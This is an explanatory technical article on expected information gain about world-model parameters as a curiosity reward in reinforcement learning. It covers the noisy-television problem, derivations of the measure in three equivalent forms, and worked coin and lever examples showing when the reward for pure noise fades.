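# Expected information gain about world-model parameters as a curiosity reward

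## Curiosity rewards and the noisy television problem

In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In many tasks, rewards are so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers then often add a second reward, usually called curiosity, that the agent computes for itself. The simplest curiosity reward is for surprise, meaning observations that the agent predicted badly. Expected information gain instead rewards observations that should change the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. The two rewards differ most clearly when the environment contains pure noise, and the standard example is a television showing static.

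### The learning loop and rare rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop of discrete steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions. The environment responds with a next state s′ and a reward r. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition. Transitions may be random, meaning that the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. Often the agent sees only an observation, such as a camera image, that leaves part of the state hidden.

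Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

This works well when rewards are frequent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested agents where rewards are rare, in a nine-room maze built in the shooting game Doom. The only reward is +1 for finding a vest, and from the two harder starting rooms the best routes take 270 and 350 steps. Their agent without a curiosity reward failed from both rooms, because a policy that never reaches the vest gets no signal about which actions were good. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a well-known case of the same difficulty, with rewards hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, according to Burda, Edwards and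 colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*.

An intrinsic reward supplements the task reward. At every step, the agent receives the task reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β sets how much curiosity counts relative to the task. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses this form. Methods differ in what the intrinsic reward measures, but most start from a model of the environment.

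### World models, beliefs and bits

A world model learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and action a. Its parameters θ (the weights, in a neural network) determine the probability p(s′ | s, a, θ) it assigns to each possible next state. Ordinary training finds one good value of θ, whereas a Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over all values. This distribution is called the prior before the agent sees any data, and the posterior, p(θ | D), after it sees data D. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior for each θ by the probability that θ assigns to the data, then rescaling so that the total is 1.

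Suppose the agent's only action is to flip one coin, drawn from a bag where half the coins are fair and half have heads on both sides. The parameter θ is the type of coin, and the prior gives each type a probability of one half. If the flip shows tails, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is one. If it shows heads, the posterior probabilities are one third for the fair coin and two thirds for the double-headed one.

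Three quantities from information theory measure what happens here. With logarithms to base 2, all of them come out in bits.

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures how unpredictable an outcome is: 1 bit for a flip of a fair coin, 0 for a double-headed one, and 0.81 for a coin fresh from the bag, which shows heads three times in four.
- KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/p(x)], measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p: tails moves the belief about the coin by 1 bit, heads by only 0.08.
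- Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), measures how much knowing one thing reduces, on average, the entropy of another: knowing the type of coin brings the entropy of the flip from 0.81 down to an average of 0.5, so flip and type share 0.31 bits.

The agent can't be sure how the coin from the bag will land, partly because it does not know which type of coin it holds. This uncertainty is called epistemic because more data, in this case more flips, would remove it. A fair coin is also random even to an agent that knows it is fair, and uncertainty that remains however much data the agent collects is called aleatoric. Of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty in the first flip, 0.31 are epistemic and 0.5 are aleatoric. Once tails has appeared, the agent knows the coin is fair, so the next flip has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric.

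### Why the reward for surprise does not fade

The prediction-error reward does not use this distinction. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as the surprisal of the transition, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the world model gave to the outcome. In practice, the paper uses the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome, which equals the surprisal up to constants if the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width.

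Rewarding prediction error can drive exploration because a model predicts badly where it has seen little data, so the reward draws the agent to unfamiliar places. As the model trains on data from those places, its errors shrink, the reward drops and the agent moves on. The study ran agents on 54 environments without any task reward. In 75% of the Atari games, an agent that predicted learned features of the image rather than raw pixels collected more game points than one acting at random. Pathak and colleagues had already seen a similar agent cross more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. on curiosity alone.

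Lack of data is only one reason a prediction can be wrong. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list three others: the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to fit it, or training may fail to find a good fit that exists. A prediction-error reward combines errors from all four sources, although only those caused by lack of data are a guide to what is worth exploring.

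A fair coin keeps producing prediction error, and therefore reward, even after a world model has learned everything there is to learn about it. The model gives heads a probability of one half, so the surprisal of either outcome is −log₂ ½, or 1 bit. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction under squared error is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 on every flip, for an error of 0.25. Further training can't lower either figure, since no better predictor exists. A double-headed coin, by contrast, stops producing reward as soon as the model has learned it. Burda and colleagues state the general rule in their large-scale study. Even under a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent will look for the transitions with the highest entropy.

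Suppose the curiosity reward has a weight β of 0.01, as in the large-scale study's experiments combining curiosity with task rewards in Atari games, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that flips a fair coin at every step forever receives a weighted curiosity reward of 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of 1. A task reward of +1 that is 270 steps away has a discounted value of 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 0.07. An agent that maximises its return should therefore keep flipping the coin unless it would receive a lot of curiosity reward on the way to the goal. These numbers are only an illustration, because actual implementations rescale the intrinsic reward. A smaller β makes the coin less attractive relative to a goal the agent has already found, but it doesn't help an agent that has yet to find one, because it reduces the reward for real novelty in the same proportion.

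Static on a screen produces more surprisal than a coin flip because surprisal adds up over independent pixels. If each pixel in a patch of 100 is black or white with equal probability, even the best possible model has a surprisal of 100 bits per frame. Under squared error, the best prediction is a uniform grey, which has the same error on every frame.

### Where the television comes from

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) criticizes Schmidhuber's own earlier scheme, which rewarded a controller whenever its world model disagreed with reality. The paper argues that in a non-deterministic environment, such a controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep receiving reward even though the model can't be expected to improve. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) gives the example of an agent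 in front of a screen of white noise, whose data are highly unpredictable but uninteresting. It compares this agent with one that always stays in the dark, whose data are also uninteresting despite being perfectly predictable. Pathak and colleagues credit the television example to a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber and add the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which stay hard to predict but make no difference to the agent.

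The 2018 large-scale study by Burda and colleagues called the "noisy-TV problem" "a common thought experiment". They had seen no sign of the problem in their games, so they tested for it in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a single reward of +1 at the goal. Without a television in the maze, agents with a curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without one never found it. Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents learned to reach the goal consistently.

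Later accounts tend to overstate the result. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, write that the agent learns to switch channels forever. In their own experiments, an agent with a prediction-error reward did something similar without a television. In randomly generated mazes where one of the standard actions fired a weapon, it learned to shoot until it ran out of ammunition, apparently because each shot changed the picture in ways its model predicted poorly.

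### Noise that is always there and noise the agent sets off

The television in that maze differs from Schmidhuber's screen of static in whether the agent controls the noise, which matters a great deal for the remedies. Hou and colleagues separate the case where the television is already on, whatever the agent does, from the case where the agent holds the remote control and sets off the noise by its own action.

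Pathak and colleagues tested noise of the first sort by filling a fixed region, 40% of the image, with white noise. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, then had the agent predict the features this network learned. White noise does not help identify the action, so training does not encourage the network to represent it. With these features the agent achieved a perfect score in the 270-step version of the Doom maze despite the noise, while an agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had on clean images. Noise of this kind is present wherever the agent goes and adds roughly the same amount to the reward in every state. It obscures the differences in reward between familiar and unfamiliar places, but it does not make any one place more rewarding than the others.

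If the agent has a remote control for the television, the noise produces a curiosity reward only when the agent presses the button, so the policy can learn to press it. Inverse-dynamics features, which come from training a network to predict the agent's action, also stop filtering out the noise. A sudden change of picture is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the network tends to represent the screen. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats action-dependent noise as the case that defeats these features. Recent tests often use this harder form. In one maze from *CIG* (2026), for example, the agent can generate new random wall colours as often as it likes without moving.

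### Paying for a change of belief

Any remedy that hides the noise from the model requires knowing what to hide. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed instead to reward the controller for the expected improvement of its world model, so that a region would stop yielding reward when the model had mastered it or when there was nothing in it to learn. In a small world of 100 states, with reactions partly random and partly deterministic, the model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster under this reward than under random search. He also mentioned the alternative of rewarding the controller for the predicted change in the model's weights.

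The idea was slow to replace the prediction-error reward because it was hard to compute. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later the paper on random network distillation still called such measures difficult to scale.

Expected information gain is a Bayesian form of this idea. It rewards the agent for how much its posterior over the world model's parameters is expected to change, averaged over the model's predicted next states. Mavor-Parker and colleagues treat this quantity as a concrete meaning of epistemic uncertainty, but note that the posterior it requires is intractable for neural networks without approximations. The coin example needs no approximation. The first flip of a coin from the bag gives a reward of 0.31 bits, since it may reveal which type of coin the agent holds. Flipping a coin that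 the agent already knows to be fair gives no reward, although even the best possible predictor still has a loss of one bit.

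## What expected information gain measures

The value of 0.31 bits for the first flip of the coin from the bag comes from a measure that statisticians had decades before anyone used it to reward a learning agent. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) used Claude Shannon's information theory to quantify how much an experiment reveals about an unknown parameter, given the experimenter's prior over its possible values. Lindley applied the measure to experiments whose purpose, like that of an agent exploring without a task, is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

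Statisticians now call this Lindley's measure. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, list its uses in developing priors, modelling data and designing experiments. Paninski describes a "somewhat scattered literature" that extends to computer vision and machine learning. MacKay's machine-learning paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derives three criteria for choosing data, depending on what the learner wants information about. All three assume that the learner's set of hypotheses is correct, which the paper says may be their main weakness.

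### The first version for reinforcement learning

Lindley's measure scores a single experiment, but an agent often has to cross states where there is nothing to learn before it reaches one where there is, so it also needs to plan a route. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, made information gain the reward and used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state, to find the route.

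Storck and colleagues' agent counts how often it has tried each state-action pair and how often each next state followed. It estimates a transition's probability by dividing the second count by the first. Each new transition changes the estimates for one pair, and the agent is rewarded for the size of the change. Storck and colleagues proposed three ways of measuring it: the summed absolute change in the probabilities, the absolute change in the entropy of the estimated distribution, and a KL divergence between the new estimates and the old. After c tries of the same pair, with c large, all three are proportional to 1/c, so the reward shrinks even if the transitions are random.

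The smaller test environment had ten states and ten actions. In nine of the states, nine actions left the agent where it was and the tenth moved it to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random, so almost everything worth learning was in that state. After 1,024 steps, the total error of the curious agents' world models, measured as KL divergence from the true probabilities, was above 65, compared with about 3 for an agent acting at random. The curious agents overtook the random agent between 8,192 and 16,384 steps, and by 262,144 steps their error was 0.35, compared with 1.07 for the random agent. In a version with 100 states and 100 actions, the curious agent needed 26 million steps to bring the total entropy of its model to 459.0, close to the true value of 460.5, while random search needed 1.6 billion steps.

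The paper's stated aim is to maximise expected information gain, but its reward differs in two ways. The agent receives the reward after the transition, for a change that has already happened. The reward also measures a change in point estimates, because the agent has no posterior over the true probabilities. The first try of any pair therefore earns no reward, and the second earns one only if its outcome differs from the first. Such an agent would get no reward for the first flip of the coin from the bag, which a Bayesian agent values at 0.31 bits.

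That difference affects which work came first. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) credits *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) with the first information-gain bonus. VIME maintains a distribution over the parameters of its world model, a neural network, and rewards the agent for changes in that distribution. The credit is fair for this narrower idea, but reinforcement-learning agents were already being rewarded for information gain in 1995.

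### Three equal forms

Suppose the agent is in state s and is considering action a. Let p(θ) be its posterior over the world model's parameters before it acts, and p(θ | s′) its posterior after it has seen the next state s′. The state, the action and all earlier data stay fixed throughout, so the notation leaves them out, and the world model's probability for s′ becomes p(s′ | θ). The agent's overall prediction averages over the parameters:

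p(s′) = Σ_θ p(θ) p(s′ | θ)

The most direct definition of expected information gain, EIG, is the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters. Call this the entropy form:

EIG(s, a) = H(θ) − Σ_s′ p(s′) H(θ | s′)

Here H(θ | s′) is the entropy of the posterior after one particular next state. Writing out both entropies gives:

= −Σ_θ p(θ) log p(θ) + Σ_s′ p(s′) Σ_θ p(θ | s′) log p(θ | s′)

The next step uses the fact that an agent can't expect its belief to move in any particular direction. If it averages its possible new posteriors, weighting each by the probability of the outcome that would produce it, it gets its old posterior back: Σ_s′ p(s′) p(θ | s′) = p(θ). Substituting this for the p(θ) outside the first logarithm puts both terms under the same sums:

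= Σ_s′ p(s′) Σ_θ p(θ | s′) [log p(θ | s′) − log p(θ)]

= Σ_s′ p(s′) KL(p(θ | s′) ‖ p(θ))

This is the KL form, the expected divergence of the new posterior from the old. Bayes' rule then turns it into a statement about predictions. The rule gives p(θ | s′) / p(θ) = p(s′ | θ) / p(s′), and also p(s′) p(θ | s′) = p(θ) p(s′ | θ). With both substitutions, the expression becomes:

= Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | θ) [log p(s′ | θ) − log p(s′)]

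= H(s′) − Σ_θ p(θ) H(s′ | θ)

The last line, the predictive form, is the entropy of the agent's overall prediction minus the average entropy of its predictions under each individual parameter setting. All three forms equal the mutual information between the next state and the parameters. For continuous states and parameters, the same steps hold with integrals in place of sums. The KL form also shows that expected information gain is never negative, since KL divergence is never negative, and that it is zero only if no outcome the agent considers possible would change its belief.

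The derivation relies on two conditions. First, choosing an action must not in itself tell the agent anything about θ, which Houthooft and colleagues also assume. Second, the average over next states must use the agent's own prediction p(s′). Houthooft and colleagues instead write the KL form as an average over the environment's true dynamics, so the equality generally fails unless the agent's predictions match the true probabilities.

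### A worked example

An agent can pull a lever that sometimes opens a door. Under hypothesis A, a pull opens the door one time in ten, and under hypothesis B, nine times in ten. The agent gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, so the entropy of its belief is 0.469 bits. The probability it assigns to a pull opening the door is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The table shows how each outcome would change its belief.

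| Outcome | Probability | New probability of A | New parameter entropy (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL from old to new belief (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 0.18 | 0.500 | 1.000 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| Door stays shut | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.095 | 0.374 | 0.096 |

- Entropy form: 0.469 − (0.18 × 1.000 + 0.82 × 0.095) = 0.211 bits.
- KL form: 0.18 × 0.737 + 0.82 × 0.096 = 0.211 bits.
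- Predictive form: a probability of 0.18 has an entropy of 0.680 bits, and each hypothesis alone predicts with an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the difference is 0.211 bits.

(The figure 0.469 appears both as the entropy of the belief and as the entropy of each hypothesis's prediction only because the example uses 0.9 and 0.1 for both.)

Entropy reduction and KL divergence are different measures of what an agent learns from a single observation, and they agree only after averaging over outcomes. In the table, if the door opens, the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses rises from 0.469 bits to a full bit, because it was fairly sure of A and now considers both hypotheses equally likely. Yet the agent learns most from this outcome as measured by KL divergence, which is 0.737 bits. If the door stays shut, its uncertainty falls by 0.374 bits, although its belief barely changes.

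### What the predictive form saves

An agent can in principle compute any of the three forms before it acts, because each one averages over possible outcomes. The entropy and KL forms take a lot of computation, since the agent has to work out the posterior it would hold after each possible next state for every action it is considering. With 10 actions and 100 possible next states, a single decision requires up to 1,000 hypothetical updates.

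*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) applied the predictive form to active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. This avoids a separate posterior update for every candidate example and possible answer, because every term depends only on the posterior the learner already has. The predictive form also uses the entropies of predictions rather than parameters. A posterior over parameters may have very many dimensions, which usually makes its entropy intractable, and the entropy form is not even well defined in models with infinitely many parameters. If the answer is yes or no, the predictive form needs only the entropies of distributions over two outcomes.

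Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because the predictive form is large when the learner is unsure overall but each setting of the parameters makes a confident prediction. The lever is such a case, since A predicts a shut door and B an open one, each with 90% confidence. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) applies the same expression to world models and identifies it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much a set of probability distributions disagree. Here, the distributions are the next-state predictions of all the world models the agent thinks possible.

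The value of a transition then depends only on the agent's current belief, so the agent can calculate it without making the transition. This allows what Shyam and colleagues call active exploration, in which the agent plans to reach states where its possible world models make different predictions. A reactive agent must first find something informative by accident before it can learn from the reward to return. By then the novelty may have worn off, and the agent has to unlearn its tendency to return. The agents in VIME and the 1995 experiments are reactive.

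The predictive form still requires the current posterior p(θ), which is intractable for a neural network, so practical methods must approximate it, for example with an ensemble of trained models.

### Realised gain and expected gain

VIME adds the realised information gain from each observed transition, measured as a KL divergence, to the task reward. The agent can compute this gain only after the next state arrives. Reinforcement learning averages these rewards over many transitions whose outcomes come from the real environment, whereas the expected gain weights outcomes by the agent's own predictions.

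In the lever example, the agent expects to gain 0.211 bits from a first pull. If B is true, the door opens nine times in ten, and the average realised gain is 0.9 × 0.737 + 0.1 × 0.096, or about 0.673 bits. If A is true, it is about 0.160 bits. The agent's estimate is the average of these two, weighted by its belief in each hypothesis, so an agent that is confident and wrong underestimates how much it would learn from pulling the lever. A reward for realised gain would correct this mistake only after the agent had pulled the lever for some other reason.

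When outcomes are averaged using their true probabilities, the average KL divergence also need not equal the average reduction in entropy. If B is true, the first pull raises the entropy of the agent's belief by 0.441 bits on average, while the average KL divergence is 0.673 bits. The choice of formula therefore matters for any method that rewards observed transitions. Caron and colleagues write the information gain of a transition as the parameter entropy before it minus the entropy after. Used as a reward for a single observed next state, that formula would give the agent −0.531 bits for seeing the door open, penalising it for finding out that it might be wrong.

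*The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint, 2014) studied a related failure in a learner that picks one query at a time. In one example, the learner must decide which of two Gaussian processes (models that define a probability distribution over functions) generated its data. The first two observations happen to favour the wrong one, raising its probability to around 90%. The query with the greatest expected fall in entropy is then very close to the points already sampled, because evidence for the right model would at first make the learner less certain.

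The entropy and KL forms are equal and pick the same query, so switching from one to the other can't help here. Kulick and colleagues instead reverse the divergence and maximise the expected value of KL(p(θ) ‖ p(θ | s′)), with the old belief first. For the lever, this reversed criterion equals 0.245 bits rather than 0.211. In their example, using it led to a much faster recovery from the misleading start.

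Houthooft and colleagues also tried the reversed divergence and noticed no significant difference. They explain that the two directions agree when each observation changes the belief only slightly. This is plausible for the weights of a network that learns from many transitions, because each transition has little effect. With only two hypotheses, a single observation can change the belief a lot, and then the direction matters.

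### Predictive entropy

Without its second term, the predictive form reduces to the predictive entropy, H(s′). This is the surprisal the agent expects from its own prediction, so it is close to the prediction-error reward. For the lever, it is 0.680 bits. Expected information gain subtracts the 0.469 bits of uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true.

The subtraction can change which action looks best. Suppose a second lever opens its door half the time under both A and B. Its predictive entropy is one bit, which is higher than the first lever's, but the agent learns nothing from pulling it about which hypothesis is true. An agent that maximised predictive entropy would choose the second lever, and one that maximised expected information gain would choose the first.

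Omitting the subtracted term is harmless when the noise is the same for every input, because the term is then a constant that can't affect the ranking. Houlsby and colleagues discuss maximum entropy sampling, an older method that uses predictive entropy alone and was designed for such problems. In classification, the noise varies from input to input, so the method keeps selecting points near the boundary between classes, or in regions where the labels are noisy, even if the model already accounts for that noise.

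### Information about the present situation

Another related quantity is harder to tell apart from expected information gain because its formula looks almost the same. When observations leave part of the state hidden, many world models infer a latent state z, a compact internal description of the current situation. Before each observation, the model predicts a distribution over z from its memory of earlier steps. After the observation o, it infers a second distribution over z that also takes o into account.

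*DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) uses the KL divergence between these two distributions as a curiosity reward for a simulated driving robot. Mazzaglia and colleagues' latent Bayesian surprise is a similar reward. Like the realised information gain, it is the KL divergence of the belief after an observation from the belief before it. But this belief is about the current state of the world, whereas information gain as defined above concerns θ, the parameters that govern how the state changes.

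Suppose an agent flips a coin it already knows to be fair, and let z be the side that lands up. The agent gives heads and tails equal probability before each flip and knows the result afterwards, so the KL divergence over z is one bit every time. But the information gain over the world-model parameters θ is zero, because the agent learns nothing new about the coin.

In this example, the latent-state reward equals the surprisal, as it does whenever an observation completely reveals a discrete z, because the divergence then reduces to −log p(z). If the observation leaves some doubt about z, the average reward is the mutual information between o and z. Noise that the model attributes to the sensor then doesn't contribute to the reward, but randomness in the situation itself still does. Chakraborty describes the bonus more accurately, as a measure of the world model's surprise or prediction error.

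Whether an unknown belongs to θ or to z depends on how long it lasts. If the agent keeps one coin from the bag for its whole life, the type of coin is a parameter, and what the agent learns about it stays useful. If someone replaces the coin before every flip, the type is part of the current situation, and the agent has to learn it again for each coin. The lasting parameter would then be the proportion of fair coins in the bag.

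An agent may want information about only some of its parameters. For this case, Houlsby and colleagues divide θ into parameters of interest and nuisance parameters. In the subtracted term, they average the predictions over the nuisance parameters before taking the entropies, so uncertainty about those parameters counts as noise. The score then counts only what an observation reveals about the parameters of interest. Someone has to choose the parameters of interest in advance. The agents in VIME and *Model-Based Active Exploration* do not divide their parameters this way.

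## Why pure noise should earn nothing, and what that assumes

The coins in the bag came in only two types, and the agent knew both. With most noise, the agent has to learn the statistics from observation. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and the agent has a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1. The agent gives heads a probability of one half, so its predictive entropy for the first flip is 1 bit. If it knew θ, its remaining uncertainty about the flip would average 0.721 bits. The expected information gain of the first flip is therefore 0.279 bits.

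As the agent flips the coin, its belief about θ stays within the family of Beta distributions. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), each head adds one to the first number, and each tail adds one to the second. After 99 heads and 99 tails the belief is Beta(100, 100), a narrow peak around one half. The next flip is exactly as unpredictable as the first, with a predictive entropy of 1 bit, but its expected information gain is only about 0.0036 bits. For any belief Beta(a, a) with whole-number a, the gain is

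ln 2 − [1/(a+1) + 1/(a+2) + … + 1/(2a)]

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). After a large number n of flips, this is close to 1/(2n).

Noise with unknown statistics therefore earns a reward at first. An agent flipping a fair coin greatly reduces its uncertainty about θ, even though it never gets better at predicting the flips. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) overlooks this when it says that information gain keeps agents away from stochastic areas because they can't predict stochastic transitions and so don't reduce their uncertainty. A more defensible claim is that the reward for pure noise shrinks towards zero, and soon enough for the agent to move on.

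### The argument and its premises

Television static comes from a fixed distribution. As the agent watches, its belief about that distribution settles, and after that no single frame can change the belief much, however surprising the frame is. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* traces this kind of example, the "snow-screen paradox", to Itti and Baldi, who used it to distinguish surprisal from Bayesian surprise, their name for realised information gain.

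If the agent considers only a finite number of hypotheses, the total expected reward from noise is also capped. The expected gains from successive observations add up to the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief, which can't exceed the belief's initial entropy. The coin from the bag can yield at most one bit on average, however often the agent flips it. A continuous θ has no such cap, but for a single unknown probability, the total grows only as fast as ½ ln n, where n is the number of observations.

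*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of Bayesian reinforcement-learning agents, includes a grid world with a tile beside the starting position that emits uniformly random observations. Two agents that sought high entropy stopped exploring and kept watching the tile, while an agent that sought information gain explored normally. (The distinction between entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents comes from Orseau and colleagues, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).) Watching the tile did not change the information-seeking agent's posterior, so the hypotheses it still considered must all have made the same predictions about the tile. Noise earns no reward, even when first observed, if every hypothesis already gives its distribution correctly.

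The general argument needs four premises:

1. The model can represent the noise, meaning that some value of θ gives the true distribution of outcomes.
2. The noise has few unknown parameters.
3. The statistics of the noise stay the same.
4. The agent computes its posterior correctly.

### What has a proof

Caron and colleagues prove a version of the argument for continuous states. They assume that s′ = f(s, a) + ε, where f is an unknown function and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Both f and σ² are part of θ, and their true values never change. Their consistency result, Proposition 3.1, is that if the posterior concentrates on the true parameters as the number n of transitions grows, the information gain from a further transition converges to zero in probability.

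Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that two conditions ensure that the posterior concentrates. The prior must give some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one in KL divergence. There must also be statistical tests that distinguish the true model from models further away, with error probabilities that shrink exponentially as n grows.

Corollary 3.2 applies this result to an agent that also has a task. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a policy. Since the curiosity reward vanishes, the value function that includes it converges to the value function of the task alone, so curiosity does not permanently distort what the agent is trying to do.

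Proposition 3.3 also gives the rate at which the gain falls for an agent with a Gaussian-process prior over f. Let d be the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and let α measure the smoothness of the true f, roughly the number of derivatives it has. If the prior uses a Matérn kernel (a standard choice that fixes how smooth the functions are) matched to α, the gain falls as n^(−1/(2 + d/α)). With α = 2 and d = 2, this is n^(−1/3), so reducing the gain tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. With d = 10, it is n^(−1/7), and the same reduction takes ten million times as much. Caron and colleagues note that this rate applies to passive or random sampling, and that an agent choosing its own data can sometimes learn faster.

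The results support the television argument less than they appear to, because the theorem assumes the same noise variance in every state, while a noisy television is much noisier than its surroundings. With equal noise everywhere, predictive entropy alone would rank the states correctly. Caron and colleagues don't prove a theorem for noise that varies by state. They illustrate that case with a regression problem in which predictive entropy spikes in a noisy region with plenty of data, but expected information gain stays low.

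The proof also has a gap. Its last step subtracts the entropy of a belief concentrated on a single point from itself and gets zero, but for continuous parameters that entropy is minus infinity, so the difference is undefined. The conclusion does hold for the coin of unknown bias, where the gain falls as 1/(2n). But the coin also suggests that the stated rate is pessimistic. Caron and colleagues use the rate at which the posterior narrows as the rate for the gain, and the agent's belief about the coin narrows only as 1/√n, much more slowly than the gain falls.

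### Noise the model can't represent

Suppose an agent is estimating the mean of a noisy sensor reading. Its belief about the mean is Gaussian, with mean m and variance v = 0.01, and it assumes that the noise has a variance of 1. After one reading, the belief has a new mean m′ and a new variance v′ = 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The realised gain, in nats, is

KL = ½ [v′/v − 1 − ln(v′/v) + (m′ − m)²/v]

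The mean moves by about 1% of the difference between the reading and m. If the true noise variance is 1, the last term in the brackets averages about 0.0099, the others nearly cancel, and the average gain is about 0.005 nats. If it is 100, the squared differences are about a hundred times as large, so the last term averages 0.98 and the average gain is about 0.49 nats.

An agent rewarded for realised gain would thus receive about a hundred times too much reward for watching this sensor. The reward still falls as 1/n, because the agent's belief narrows with every reading, whatever its value. But after n readings the gain is about 50/n nats instead of 0.5/n, so it takes 10,000 readings to fall to 0.005 nats, rather than 100. An agent rewarded for expected gain avoids this particular error. It averages over its own predictions, which assume a noise variance of 1, so after 100 readings it still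 expects to gain 0.005 nats.

Letting the agent learn the noise variance solves the problem if the variance is the same everywhere. If it varies between states, the model needs a separate estimate for each one. For example, if 1% of the data come from a television with variance 100 and the rest from places with variance 1, a model with a single variance parameter will estimate it at about 2. That understates the television's variance by a factor of 50, so the realised gain there is about 50 times too high.

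A wrong model can also keep the agent's belief from ever settling. The lever described earlier opens a door one time in ten under hypothesis A and nine times in ten under B. If it actually opens the door half the time, each opening multiplies the odds of B by nine and each failure divides them by nine. The odds therefore wander at random and keep returning to even, where the agent expects to learn the most from a pull. Over 10,000 pulls, the realised gains add up to roughly 125 bits, and the expected gains, recomputed before each pull, to roughly 80. Under its own prior, the agent should have expected at most 0.469 bits from the lever in total. Rewarding expected gain does not prevent this, because the agent keeps expecting the next pull to help it decide between A and B, when both are false.

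In the extreme case, a model treats nothing as random. Suppose the agent believes that the result of every coin flip is fixed in advance and has to be learned separately. Each flip then reveals one unknown parameter, for a gain of one bit, and the reward never declines. This is correct under the agent's model, in which each result is a new fact to learn.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that a model's predictions reflect design decisions made with incomplete knowledge and are not guaranteed to match the process that generates the data. Exploration makes a match harder to achieve, because the designer has to choose the model before knowing what the agent will find.

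### Noise with many parameters

A correct model can still take a long time to learn the statistics of a complicated source. After n observations, an agent typically knows each parameter to within a margin proportional to 1/√n. With k parameters, the volume of plausible settings has shrunk by a factor proportional to n^(k/2), so the agent has gained about (k/2) ln n nats in total. The nth observation contributes about k/(2n) nats.

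Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby reach this result in *Predictability, complexity and learning* using predictive information, the mutual information between the past and future of a time series. If outcomes are independent given the parameters, the past and future share information only through the parameters, so the predictive information is the information the past gives about them. For a model with finitely many parameters, it grows logarithmically with the number of observations, with a coefficient proportional to the number of parameters. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* gives the leading term as (K/2) log N for K parameters and N observations.

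The table applies the formula to four random sources and shows how many observations the agent needs before the expected information gain from the next one falls below 0.01 nats.

| Random source | Unknown parameters | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One coin of unknown bias | 1 | 50 |
| Screen of 100 black-or-white pixels, each with its own bias | 100 | 5,000 |
| The same screen, with an unknown correlation for every pair of pixels | 5,050 | 252,500 |
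| A state with 100 actions, each leading to one of 100 states at random | 9,900 | 495,000 |

The last row is the random state from Storck and colleagues' larger world, where the agent earned its reward by visiting that state. In an experiment about distraction, the same state would count as a noisy television. The agent does learn something there, but it may be of no use for anything else.

In the earlier example, with a curiosity weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 270 steps away was worth about 0.07. Under a reward for information gain, measured in bits, continuing to watch the noise after n observations is worth at most about 0.72k/n. This bound drops below the value of the goal after about 11 flips of the coin, or about 1,100 frames of the screen of 100 independent pixels.

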